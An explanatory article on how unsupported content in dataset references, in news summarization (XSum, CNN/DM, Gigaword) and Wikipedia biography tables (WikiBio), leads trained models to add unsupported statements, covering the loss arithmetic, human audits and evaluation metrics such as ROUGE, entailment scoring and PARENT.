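# Source-reference divergence: how unsupported content in training references leads models to add unsupported content

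## What source-reference divergence is and why training reproduces it

Source-reference divergence is a mismatch between the source and the reference in a training example for a system that generates text. The source is the input on which the system must base its output, such as a news article, table, passage, or patient record. The reference is a human-written text paired with that source, which developers use as the training target and often as the standard in evaluation. Most research on divergence concerns references that contain information absent from their sources.

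Models that summarize documents, describe tables or answer questions from a passage learn from large collections of sources paired with references, and they often produce statements that their sources do not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) names divergence as the main data-related cause of this problem, and *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists it among the causes for current systems. The proposed mechanism is that a model trained on references that go beyond their sources learns to do the same. The people who wrote the references usually knew the facts they added, but the model often lacks such knowledge.

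### Faithful and factual

Suppose a dataset contains this invented article: "The council in Marlow Bay voted on Tuesday to close the town's swimming pool. A new roof would have cost £2 million, the mayor told reporters."

The summary "Marlow Bay is to close its swimming pool" is faithful because it contains only what the article supports. Suppose the reference is instead "Marlow Bay is to close its 1930s swimming pool", and the pool did open in 1934. The decade is factual, meaning true in the world, but nobody could infer it from the article. It is unsupported content, which many papers call hallucination whether or not it is true. A model that wrote "1960s" would add something both unsupported and false.

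Both decades are extrinsic hallucinations because they add information that isn't in the article. "Marlow Bay is to spend £2 million on its swimming pool" is an intrinsic hallucination because the town, the sum and the pool all come from the article, but the summary misrepresents how they relate. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) draw this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, and they do not count paraphrases or sound inferences as hallucinations. A summary can also be faithful but factually wrong, for example if the £2 million in the article is a mistake and the summary repeats it.

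Papers use "extrinsic" differently. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call a statement extrinsic when it contradicts the training data or external reality, so the true "1930s" would not be extrinsic under their definition.

Researchers also disagree about whether it is a fault to add true information that the source doesn't contain. Maynez and colleagues think such an addition is acceptable if it improves the summary and is factual given the article and background knowledge. Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats these additions with caution because they can't be verified from the source. Training on references that contain them can be a concern on either view, because a model may learn from a true addition only that it should add something there.

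### How pairs come to diverge

Many datasets are large because their builders paired existing texts by a rule of thumb instead of commissioning references. WikiBio, a dataset for generating short biographies, uses the fact box of a Wikipedia article as the source and the article's first sentence as the reference, although that sentence was not written from the box. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Michael Dahlquist, a drummer. His box lists his dates, birthplace, occupation and instrument. The first sentence adds that he played in the band Silkworm, which no system could be expected to produce from the box alone. It also leaves out his birthplace, so each text contains information that the other lacks.

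News datasets have the same problem, in part because the writers drew on their own knowledge. XSum, a collection of BBC articles, uses the introductory sentence of each article as the reference and the rest as the source. The journalist wrote that sentence to introduce the story and had no reason to limit it to facts repeated later in the article. In one example from Maynez and colleagues, the source reports that Zac Goldsmith won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The reference gives the year of the election, 2016, but the rest of the article does not. A fine-tuned model also added "2016", correctly, but in the same sentence it misnamed the candidate Zac Goldwin and described him as seeking Labour's nomination.

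References can diverge from a source even when people are asked to write from it. In several dialogue datasets, crowd workers received a snippet of knowledge and had to converse about it. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, point out that the workers had little incentive to stick to the snippet. Some may have ignored it, drawn on their own knowledge or even assumed a fictional persona.

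In some tasks a good text contains more than the data, so removing unsupported content from the references also removes something readers want. Basketball reports are the standard example. *Map&Make* (2025) notes that the summaries in RotoWire, a dataset of match statistics and reports, often cover recent form, players on a streak and coming fixtures, although the statistics describe a single match. A report without these would be worse. *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020) nonetheless says that this ungrounded material impedes models from learning to write accurate statements. Ji and colleagues observe that opinions and outside facts similarly make open-ended dialogue systems more engaging, and that researchers have found extrinsic hallucination to be the inevitable result.

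### Why the loss is lowest when the model copies the habit

A language model writes one word (more exactly, one token, which may be part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability that depends on the source and on the words so far. Training adjusts the model to lower a penalty, the loss, on the references. For a source $x$ and a reference $y$ the loss is

$$-\log \hat p(y \mid x),$$

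where $\hat p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gave to the whole reference. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.7, a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, and a probability of zero costs infinity. Nothing in the formula depends on whether $x$ supports $y$. An unsupported word in a reference counts exactly as much as a supported one.

Now take a group of sources that contain no clue to some detail which their references may add. Let $q_k$ be the share of references that take option $k$, where one option is to add nothing and each of the others is a particular detail. Since no clue separates the sources, the model can do no better than to give option $k$ the same probability $p_k$ for all of them. The average loss on this detail is then

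$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k + \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every $p_k$ equals $q_k$. So the loss is lowest when the model adds details as often as the references do, in the same proportions. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, use the same decomposition for the full distribution of references. They conclude that the loss itself, rather than any particular model design, forces a model to reproduce invalid references along with valid ones.

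We can also see this by multiplying the probability of every output that adds a detail by a common factor and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, a step adapted from Kalai and colleagues. When the factor is one, the slope of the loss with respect to it equals the share of the model's outputs that add a detail minus the share of references that do. If 60% of references add a detail but only 20% of the model's outputs do, the slope is −0.4, so a small increase in additions lowers the loss. Training therefore raises the model's share until it matches the references' share. Statisticians call a model calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies in this way. Kalai and colleagues make their argument about pretraining, when a model first learns from a large corpus, but the arithmetic is the same for any training with this loss. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, which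 optimizes a reward instead.

A large network can lower its loss further by memorizing which detail goes with which training example, but this doesn't help with a new source. Whether a source gives any clue to a detail also depends on what the model has already learned. A model whose pretraining covered the London mayoral election may be able to supply the year, 2016, where a smaller model could only guess.

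Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D, and sorted the questions by how well the pretrained model could already answer them. In one training set, the correct letters were evenly spread throughout. In the other, the target answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right letter on new questions that were familiar. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C. The researchers kept all other training details fixed, so the unfamiliar examples must account for the difference. These questions had no source text, but a model that has to supply a year its source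 article omits is in much the same position.

Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 reference headlines by hand from Gigaword, a dataset of news texts paired with their headlines, and found that 35% required facts absent from the text. One text reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and its headline adds that the upgrade becomes available "Thursday". They argue that a model that gives high probability to "Thursday" there must also frequently invent days in other headlines. Headlines that required new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for those that followed from the text. This gap would be expected if little in the text predicts the added facts, but headline length may explain part of it because the loss is summed over words.

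### A worked example: the missing year

A hypothetical dataset has 100 articles, each about an event whose year the text omits. Of the 100 references, 60 add the correct year and 40 leave it out. Half of the added years are 2014, a third are 2015 and a sixth are 2016, and the events in all 100 articles are split among the three years in the same proportions. Nothing in an article hints at the event's year.

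The loss is lowest for a model that gives a 40% probability to adding no year, 30% to 2014, 20% to 2015 and 10% to 2016. Its average loss on this choice is about 1.28. A cautious model that gives 97% to adding no year and 1% to each of the years has a loss of about 2.78, although its summaries would almost always be faithful. A model that adds a year 90% of the time, with the three years in the right proportions, has a loss of about 1.59, which is also higher than the minimum.

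The best model's output depends on decoding, the procedure that turns its probabilities into text. If it samples from those probabilities, it adds a year to about 60 of 100 summaries of similar new articles. About 30 of these summaries contain "2014", which is right in half of them. About 20 contain "2015", which is right in a third, and about 10 contain "2016", which is right in a sixth. In total, about 23 of the added years are correct and 37 are false, even though the references contained no false years.

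Suppose instead that the model always picks the most likely next word. Where a year could follow, "in" has a probability of 60%, so the model picks it over stopping. After "in", the most likely year is 2014. The model therefore adds "in 2014" to all 100 summaries, and the year is correct in 50 of them.

| Text | Summaries with a year | Correct years |
|---|---|---|
| References | 60 | 60 |
| Model, sampling | about 60 | about 23 |
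| Model, likeliest next word | 100 | 50 |
| Model, likeliest whole summary | 0 | 0 |

The table's last row uses the definition of generation in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which is finding the most probable whole output. A summary without a year, at 40%, is more probable than one with "2014", at 30%, so the model never adds a year. Real systems usually only approximate this search, and may or may not add one. Training teaches the model to add a year without teaching it which year is correct, and the decoding method alone can then determine whether it adds years more often than its references, equally often, or never.

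If the references added an exact date instead of one of three possible years, and all 365 days were equally likely, a model that samples would still add about 60 dates, but on average fewer than one would be right. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that, for facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated model trained on error-free data has an error rate of at least roughly the share of training prompts that appear exactly once with a definite answer. For a large dataset in which each article appears once and 60% of references add such a date, this bound is roughly 60%, even though every reference is true.

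### How to test the claim on real data

The example implies that a model's additions will track those in its references. It also implies that if the year is removed from the 60 references, the loss will be lowest for a model that never adds one. Researchers have looked for evidence of both predictions.

In an audit, annotators compare a sample of references with their sources and mark unsupported content, then do the same for the outputs of models trained on that dataset. Maynez and colleagues did this for BBC news summaries. Dziri and colleagues did it for dialogue, where most models added unsupported content more often than the references did. Audits establish how common divergence is, but they are weaker evidence that it causes models to add unsupported content, because datasets also differ in other ways. Li and colleagues collect human judgements of the same models on two news datasets.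 On XSum, 60.7% of summaries by PEGASUS, a pretrained summarizer, were unfaithful, compared with 13.3% on CNN/DM. They attribute the difference mainly to the references, which contain less unsupported content in CNN/DM. But XSum also requires a single-sentence summary that a model cannot put together by copying, and that alone may lead to errors.

Unsupported content also has other causes. Ji and colleagues cite work that found it even in a dataset with very little divergence. They point to faults in how models represent the input, random sampling, and a preference for facts learned in pretraining over those in the source. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of such a preference, which references in summarization datasets did not cause. They gave GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models descriptions that fitted two similar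 scientists except for one decisive fact. Depending on the model and its settings, 2.5% to 37% of answers named the wrong scientist, in many cases even though the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

Experiments can test the cause more directly. Researchers train the same model on the original pairs and on altered ones, with the unsupported references removed, corrected or labelled, or they keep the pairs and change the training procedure. They then count the unsupported statements in the outputs. A drop is good evidence that the references contributed, provided the change did not also make the outputs shorter or vaguer, since a model that writes less has fewer chances to add unsupported content.

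## News summaries: what the audit of BBC articles found

Researchers at first judged neural summarizers almost entirely by overlap metrics, which count the words an output shares with its reference. ROUGE, the standard one, has versions that count shared single words (ROUGE-1), count shared pairs of words (ROUGE-2) and measure the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed (ROUGE-L). A summary can score well on all three and still be false.

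Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, read 100 outputs of a leading type of model trained on Gigaword headlines and found that 27 misstated the source. In one source sentence, the repatriation of Bosnian Muslim refugees was postponed because the UN refugee agency had pulled out of a joint scheme to return them. In the model's summary, the refugees themselves were postponed and the agency had pulled out of Bosnia. This summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.57, which the researchers considered high.

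Every wrong detail in that example came from the source, so the hallucination is intrinsic, as are most of the other examples in the paper. Cao, Wei and colleagues reduced false summaries from 27 in 100 to 6 without changing the references. They used parsing tools to extract short statements of who did what from each source sentence, and gave these to the model as a second input. Kang and Hashimoto later found unsupported facts in 35% of Gigaword headlines, but many of this model's errors evidently came from how it processed the source.

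Longer articles gave similar results. CNN/DM pairs articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with highlights written by the articles' own authors. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) had nine crowd workers check three models' summaries of 100 of these articles. Errors appeared in 8% of the summaries from a model that stayed close to the article's wording, and in 25% and 26% of those from two models that rewrote more freely. One summary described Prince George, then a small child, as about to give birth, when the article was referring to his mother.

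Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, found inconsistencies with the article in 60 of 200 model summaries. One summary misidentified a teacher who had tackled a gunman as the person who opened fire. They also searched the references using simple text patterns and found faulty ones in 0.47% of CNN/DM's training pairs, 5.92% of its validation pairs and 4.19% of its test pairs, and in about 3.2% of Newsroom, a collection from 38 news outlets. The faults were links to other stories, placeholder text, stray HTML and uninformative passages. For example, one reference about the footballer Michael Carrick ends by directing readers to a story about Manchester United's Christmas party.

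Stray text of this sort appears in one training pair out of 200, so it can hardly explain errors in 30% of outputs. But a pattern search finds only text that matches its patterns, and a reference that adds a true date or a person's job title looks normal. Finding such additions requires reading the article and the reference side by side.

### How XSum pairs an article with its opening sentence

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata built XSum (*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, 2018) because copying from the article scored well on existing news datasets. On the Daily Mail part of CNN/DM, copying the first four sentences gets a ROUGE-1 score of 40.7. The researchers wanted a task in which a model has to answer "What is the article about?" in one sentence of its own.

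The dataset contains 226,711 BBC articles, published between 2010 and 2017 and collected from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. The BBC's page code labels each article's introductory sentence, so a script could remove that sentence and use it as the reference. A random split put 204,045 pairs in the training set, 11,332 in validation and 11,334 in test. The average source has 431 words and the average reference 23. Copying the first remaining sentence of a source scores only 16.3 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference.

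Removing the introduction can leave the article without information the reader needs. In the paper's own example, the introduction reports that a light aircraft killed two people in an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach. Without it, the article begins with the place where "the incident" happened, and the reader has to work out from later sentences what the incident was. Those sentences do explain it, but some facts from the introduction don't appear anywhere else in the article.

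Narayan and colleagues measured how much of the wording in XSum's references is new, not how often the references add information missing from the article. They found that 36% of the words in XSum's references do not occur in the article, against 17% for both CNN and the Daily Mail. For pairs of words, the figures are 83% and about 54%. They considered this a strength of the dataset, since it forces a model to reword. But a new word doesn't necessarily add new information. The novelty count treats a reference that replaces "young girl" with "child", which is faithful, the same as one that adds the year of an election, which isn't.

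### How the annotators counted

Two years later, Maynez and colleagues, including Narayan, audited summaries of 500 articles drawn at random from XSum's test set. Each article had five summaries, the reference and one from each of four models trained on XSum. The pointer-generator is a recurrent network that can copy words from the source. TConvS2S is the convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues had designed for the dataset. Trans2S is a Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, trained from scratch. BERTS2S is also a Transformer, but its training started from the weights of BERT, a pretrained language model. The researchers dropped a fifth model, a fine-tuned GPT, because its overlap scores were poor.

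The annotators were fluent in English, and the researchers trained them with two pilot rounds on other articles. Three annotators judged each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs. They marked every stretch of the summary that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. The researchers told them to disregard the summary's quality. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked at least one of the same words as hallucinated. The annotators agreed fairly well on individual words, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.67 and 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

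Under this rule, a single word is enough to make a summary count as unfaithful, but an addition doesn't count if even one annotator overlooked it. A later round of judgements used every model summary with at least one marked hallucination. There were 1,869 of these among the 2,000 model summaries, although the unanimous rule yields only about 1,530. The larger number presumably includes summaries that only one or two annotators had marked. If so, the share of unfaithful model summaries is about 77% under the published rule and 93% if one annotator's mark is enough.

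### What they found

The table gives the results of Maynez and colleagues as percentages of summaries. Some summaries contain both types of hallucination, so the first two rows add up to more than the third.

| Type of summary | Journalists (references) | Pointer-generator | TConvS2S | Trans2S | BERTS2S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic hallucination | 7.4 | 19.9 | 17.7 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | 73.1 | 63.3 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 64.1 |
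| Either | 76.9 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 73.1 |
| Faithful | 23.1 | 24.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 | 26.9 |
| Faithful or true | not checked | 27.3 | 26.9 | 25.3 | 34.7 |

More than three quarters of the references contain something that the article does not support, usually added information. The models' totals are within four percentage points of the references'. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) and *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) understate the result for BERTS2S. Both give 64.1% as the share of its summaries with hallucinations, but that figure covers only extrinsic hallucinations, and the total is 73.1%.

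The totals were similar, but the types of unsupported content differed. All four models added outside information less often than the journalists did, and the gap was statistically significant for the pointer-generator and BERTS2S. The models' intrinsic errors, however, were more than twice as common as those in the references. Some of the references' intrinsic cases are also harmless. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President separately, without connecting them. A journalist who writes "President Obama" makes a correct connection that the article doesn't state.

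On XSum, the models did not add outside information more often than the texts they learned from did. This is consistent with the loss argument, because decoding can raise or lower the rate. These systems used beam search, which keeps several partial sentences at each step and looks for a highly probable complete one.

The models differed from the journalists mainly in whether their additions were true. For example, the reference summary of an article about Zac Goldsmith adds only the year of the mayoral election, which is correct. The pointer-generator described him as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and as already elected, although the article mentions UKIP only as a party whose supporters he hoped to attract. Trans2S described Sadiq Khan, his likely Labour rival, as a former mayor. TConvS2S called Goldsmith a former mayoral candidate, which the article does not confirm. Only BERTS2S produced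 a faithful sentence, which stated that he had been chosen to contest the election.

In the second round, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether each of the 1,869 summaries was true. The published figures count a summary as true only if all three found support for everything in it. Of the BERTS2S summaries, 73.1% were unfaithful, including 7.8% that were unfaithful but true. Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of this model's hallucinations were erroneous, but their detailed figures give about 89%. For the other three models, the detailed figures give between 93% and 97%.

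The researchers did not check the references in this way because the references were "presumably factual". That is a reasonable assumption about the BBC, but it means that the contrast between true additions by journalists and false ones by models rests on checks of the models' additions alone.

### Overlap scores and the entailment test

When references contain a lot of unsupported content, similarity to them is a poor measure of faithfulness, because a faithful summary can't match the words that the journalist added from outside the article. Maynez and colleagues computed rank correlations between several automatic scores and the annotators' judgements, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation with faithfulness was 0.16 to 0.20 for ROUGE and 0.19 for BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling.

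Earlier evidence from CNN/DM was similar. Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to rate each of the summaries that 13 systems wrote for 100 articles, and found correlations of 0.03 to 0.08 between ROUGE and ratings of factual consistency. Using more references per article did not strengthen the correlation. In the comparison by Falke and colleagues, the system with the fewest errors also had the lowest ROUGE scores.

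Scores from an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another, did better. The model needs only the article and the summary, not a reference. Maynez and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a general collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, and its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with faithfulness and 0.26 with truth. These correlations are only moderate, and the classifier overcounted contradictions. It labelled 20% of the references as contradicting their articles, whereas annotators found misrepresented information in only 7.4%.

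The audit also tested a question-answering score, for which a system generates questions that the summary answers and checks whether the article gives the same answers. The score's correlation with faithfulness was 0.04. One garbled summary described a coal mine that had collapsed through the loss of a coal mine. The system generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed, found "coal" in the article, and passed the summary.

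The entailment model doesn't need a reference, so it can also choose between outputs. For each article, Maynez and colleagues kept whichever of the four models' summaries had the highest entailment score. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, partly because the other three candidates came from weaker models. Training the entailment model further on the annotators' labels raised the faithful share only to 31.7% but recovered more than half of the lost ROUGE.

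The gain is small, and nearly seven in ten of the chosen summaries still contained unsupported content. It may not carry over to other data. Falke and colleagues had tried the same idea on CNN/DM, with 100 candidate summaries per article from a single model. Their best classifier, also a version of BERT, cut the error rate from 42.1% to 28.0% on a validation sample of articles. But that classifier wasn't available for the final test, and the one they used instead raised the error rate from 26% to 29%. A system optimized only for entailment could also learn to copy an article's first sentence, since the article always entails it.

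### Why the matching rates do not prove the cause

Maynez and colleagues attribute the additions in the references to the way XSum was built, and they were not surprised to find additions in the models' outputs too. But all four models learned from the same unaltered article-summary pairs. Without a model trained on pairs free of unsupported content, nobody can tell how many of the additions would have appeared anyway in a system that has to compress 431 words into about 23 without copying.

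Two of the audited models, Trans2S and BERTS2S, share an architecture and a training set but differ in pretraining. Their rates of extrinsic hallucination, 68.1% and 64.1%, were not significantly different, but BERTS2S wrote significantly more factually correct summaries. This is roughly what we would expect if the references determine how often a model adds unsupported content and its prior knowledge determines how often the addition is right. The result also fits other explanations, since both models had the same task of writing a single new sentence.

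Comparing across datasets shows a larger difference. The pointer-generator model had errors in 8% of its CNN/DM summaries when Falke and colleagues checked them, while the audit found unsupported content in 75.3% of its XSum summaries. As with the comparison by Li and colleagues, one objection is that a model can do fairly well on CNN/DM by copying. Both teams counted added information as a fault, but they used different annotators and different rules for combining their votes.

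Intrinsic errors, which misrepresent the article, are evidence against explaining hallucination by the references alone. They appeared in 7.4% of the journalists' summaries and 17% to 20% of the models', so the models cannot simply have been matching their references. Maynez and colleagues attribute these errors to weak understanding of the document as a whole, and they state that faults in the training data are not the only source of hallucination. The audit did not train models on data with the unsupported references removed, but later papers did, including *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022).

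### Is a true addition an error?

The audit did not settle whether a summary may add true information that is missing from the article, and whether XSum's references need cleaning depends on the answer. Maynez and colleagues argue that such additions are acceptable because people naturally draw on what they know when they summarize. Accepting every true addition made little difference to the assessment of the models, raising the best model's share of acceptable summaries from 26.9% to 34.7%.

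Cao, Dong and Cheung made a stronger case for the additions. They checked all 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a more recent pretrained model. About 68% followed from the article and 2% misrepresented it. Another 15.5% were absent from the article but true, and 14.8% were absent and either false or impossible to verify. One article about the migrant crisis refers only to "Mr Juncker". BART added his first name, Jean-Claude, and his post as President of the European Commission, both correct and useful to a reader.

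By this count, half of the added details were true, compared with about a tenth of the unfaithful BERTS2S summaries in the audit. BART may have learned more facts, but the two teams also counted different things. The audit judged whole sentences, so a summary that added one true detail and one false one counted as false. Cao, Dong and Cheung judged one detail at a time, and their figures would leave out an invented event with no name or number in it.

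They then tried to separate the good additions from the bad automatically. For a detail $e$ in a summary, let $c$ be the rest of the summary and $S$ the source. One model estimates how likely the detail is without the source, and another how likely it is with it:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(e) = P(e \mid c), \qquad p_{\text{posterior}}(e) = P(e \mid c, S).$$

The reasoning was that an article should offer no extra evidence for a wrong detail, so the detail should be about as probable with the article as without it. A simple classifier used these two probabilities and whether the detail occurs in the article. It correctly judged whether a detail was true in 91% of cases, compared with 81% for a baseline that looked only at overlap with the article. Both were 93% accurate at recognizing which details were additions.

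Cao, Dong and Cheung also used the classifier in training. When it labeled a detail in a reference as false, they penalized the model for reproducing that detail instead of encouraging it as usual. They report more factual summaries with no increase in copying. If the BBC's references are as reliable as the audit assumed, many of the penalized details were probably true but could not be confirmed from the article or the classifier's knowledge.

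Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, found that 59.9% of the locations named in XSum references do not appear in the article. They then searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for statements about the people, places and organisations that the article does mention, and found 31.6% of the missing locations there. One article covers a fire at Plasgran, in Wimblington, and its reference mentions a plastics factory in Cambridgeshire. A fine-tuned model, which had apparently learned that a summary should name a county, wrongly put the fire in Oxfordshire.

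Some of the locations missing from the articles still count as supported in the audit, because Maynez and colleagues let annotators accept anything they could infer from the article. Only a reader who knows the area would infer Cambridgeshire from Wimblington. Any published rate of unsupported content therefore depends on how much outside knowledge annotators may use, which is disputed.

Dong and colleagues conclude that such references draw on outside knowledge and that models need the missing facts. They masked the entities in a model's summary and had a second model, with access to Wikidata, fill the gaps. On XSum, among entities that the article does not mention, the match with the reference rose from 68.7% to 73.4%. On a comparable selection from CNN/DM, it rose only from 29.6% to 30.3%. They also cite the audit as evidence that many unfaithful additions are factual, but the audit's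 figures do not appear to support this.

Other researchers held to the stricter standard. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) defines a consistent summary as one that contains only statements entailed by the source. Falke and colleagues told their crowd workers to mark information as incorrect if it was not in the article, and described such information as undesired even when nothing contradicts it. A reader who has only the article cannot tell "Jean-Claude" from "Nigel", and would have little reason to trust BART's additions, since only about half of them were true.

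World knowledge also goes out of date. Dong and colleagues note that Wikidata, when they used it, listed Joe Biden as President of the United States, while XSum's articles date from 2010 to 2017. A summarizer that filled in the president's name from such a database would name the wrong president for those articles.

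## Wikipedia biographies: references that say more than the table

A text is easier to check against a table than against a news article, because a table lists its facts one by one. In *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016) built the WikiBio dataset by pairing the fact boxes of 728,321 biographies in the English Wikipedia of September 2015 with the first sentences of the articles. They used 80% of the pairs for training and 10% each for validation and testing.

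The average box has about 20 fields and 53 words. The average first sentence has 26 words, of which 9.5 also occur in the box. As with the novelty counts for XSum, the other words aren't necessarily unsupported.

Lebret and colleagues illustrate the task with Frederick Parker-Rhodes, an English linguist, plant pathologist and computer scientist. His box lists his fields of study but no occupation. One version of their model, which had little information about the box as a whole, described him as an Australian rules footballer who played for Carlton. The researchers explain that it defaulted to the most common occupation on Wikipedia for people who have died. A version that used every word in the box wrote "British computer scientist". They also note that the loss penalizes a wrong nationality or occupation no more than a wrong "a" or "the".

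In a blog post on *ToTTo*, Parikh and Wang (2021) describe a similar error, in which a neural model trained on WikiBio called the Belgian footballer Constant Vanden Stock an American figure skater.

### How much the first sentences add

Dhingra and colleagues asked three crowd workers per pair whether the reference mentioned only information that a reader could infer from the infobox. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained something extra. Agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30, well below that of the trained annotators in the XSum audit. The workers sometimes disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer. If an infobox gives Seattle as a birthplace, for instance, one worker might accept "American" and another might not.

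The exact share is therefore uncertain, but two later evaluations found similar figures. In *PARENTing via Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning to Correct Pathological Behaviors in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Soulier and colleagues, 2020), human raters judged only 32.1% of the references for 100 boxes to be factual, meaning that the box supports them. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues, 2021) reports 32.0% from the same kind of evaluation on 300 boxes.

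The 2021 paper also estimates how many words in the references are unsupported. One reference, about the cyclist Kian Emadi, adds his date of birth and the word "British" to a box that lists only his names, discipline, role and teams. The researchers' program accepted a noun, adjective or number if it was in the box or often appeared with the box's entries elsewhere in the dataset, then gave every word in a phrase the same label. It marked 23.8% of the words as unsupported. It missed about 40% of the words that people had labeled unsupported, so the true share is probably higher.

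### What models trained on these pairs wrote

The same program marked only 4.2% of the words written by a standard model trained on all of WikiBio. This is far below the rate for the references, although the loss argument predicts that a model's probabilities will match the references. Decoding probably explains part of the gap, since a search for the most probable sentence can leave out additions, as in the missing-year example. The model's sentences were shorter, averaging 13.8 words against 19.2 for the references. The program may also miss more of the model's additions, because it accepts words that often accompany the box's entries, and a model is likely to guess those words.

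A more elaborate model in the same comparison added more unsupported content. The program marked 10.1% of the model's words, and people judged only 55.0% of its sentences to be supported. The box for Wayne Dynes gives his date of birth and calls him a professor, historian and encyclopedist. The model wrote that he was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, which the box doesn't mention. It nevertheless had the highest score in the comparison on BLEU, which measures how many of an output's word sequences also occur in the reference.

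Readers may prefer a model's sentence to the reference. Dhingra and colleagues had about 500 crowd workers make 8,800 pairwise comparisons of sentences from 16 models and the references, covering 1,100 infoboxes. The researchers then gave each system a score that is higher the more often workers preferred its sentences. The best type of model, a pointer-generator, scored 0.40 and the references 0.20. A system that filled in a template scored −0.19, and the simplest neural model −0.28.

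The references lost partly because the instructions told workers to penalize a sentence for information that was not in the box, even if that information was true and valuable. The result shows that the references describe the boxes poorly, but they may still be good openings for an encyclopedia article. People have since also preferred news summaries written by large language models to reference summaries.

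### Why overlap metrics mislead

Dhingra and colleagues use Michael Dahlquist, a drummer whose reference adds a mention of the Seattle band Silkworm, as an example of the problem. They wrote three possible outputs and scored each against the reference. All three contain his name, his dates and the words "was a drummer", and differ only in the ending. The last column shows scores from PARENT, the metric they proposed.

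| Ending of the sentence | Supported by the box? | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the California band Grateful Dead | No | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| (none) | Yes | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| from Seattle, Washington | Yes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU gives the false sentence the highest score because "in the" and "band" match the reference. ROUGE gives the lowest score to the sentence with the most correct information because the subject's birthplace isn't in the reference. A developer choosing between systems with either metric could pick one that invents bands over one that reports birthplaces.

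### How PARENT works

PARENT stands for Precision And Recall of Entailed N-grams from the Table. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words. The metric compares the generated text $G$ with both the reference $R$ and the table $T$, and its calculation has four steps.

The first step estimates whether the table supports an n-gram $g$. In the simpler of two versions, this entailment probability is the share of the n-gram's words that occur anywhere in the table, including its field names:

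$$w(g) = \frac{\text{number of words of } g \text{ that occur in } T}{n}.$$

For a table that contains "Seattle" but not "from", $w$ is 1 for "Seattle" and 0.5 for "from Seattle". The other version uses the training pairs to estimate how likely each word is to appear in a reference when a given word is in the table, so it can give credit to some words that the table doesn't contain.

The second step computes precision, the share of the generated text that is correct. An n-gram earns full credit if it matches the reference, and otherwise it earns $w(g)$:

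$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g \in G} \left[\Pr(g \in R) + \Pr(g \notin R)\, w(g)\right] \#_G(g)}{\sum_{g \in G} \#_G(g)}.$$

Here $\#_G(g)$ is the number of times $g$ occurs in the generated text, and $\Pr(g \in R)$ is the share of those occurrences that the reference can match. If a word occurs twice in the generated text and once in the reference, this share is one half. Correct information from the table thus earns credit even if the reference omits it.

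The third step computes recall against the reference, meaning the share of its content that the output reproduces. Each n-gram in the reference counts only as much as the table supports it:

$$E_r^n(R) = \frac{\sum_{g \in R} \#_{G,R}(g)\, w(g)}{\sum_{g \in R} \#_R(g)\, w(g)},$$

where $\#_{G,R}(g)$ is the smaller of the two texts' counts of $g$. "Silkworm" has a $w$ of zero, so a system loses nothing by omitting it. PARENT calculates precision and this recall for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four results.

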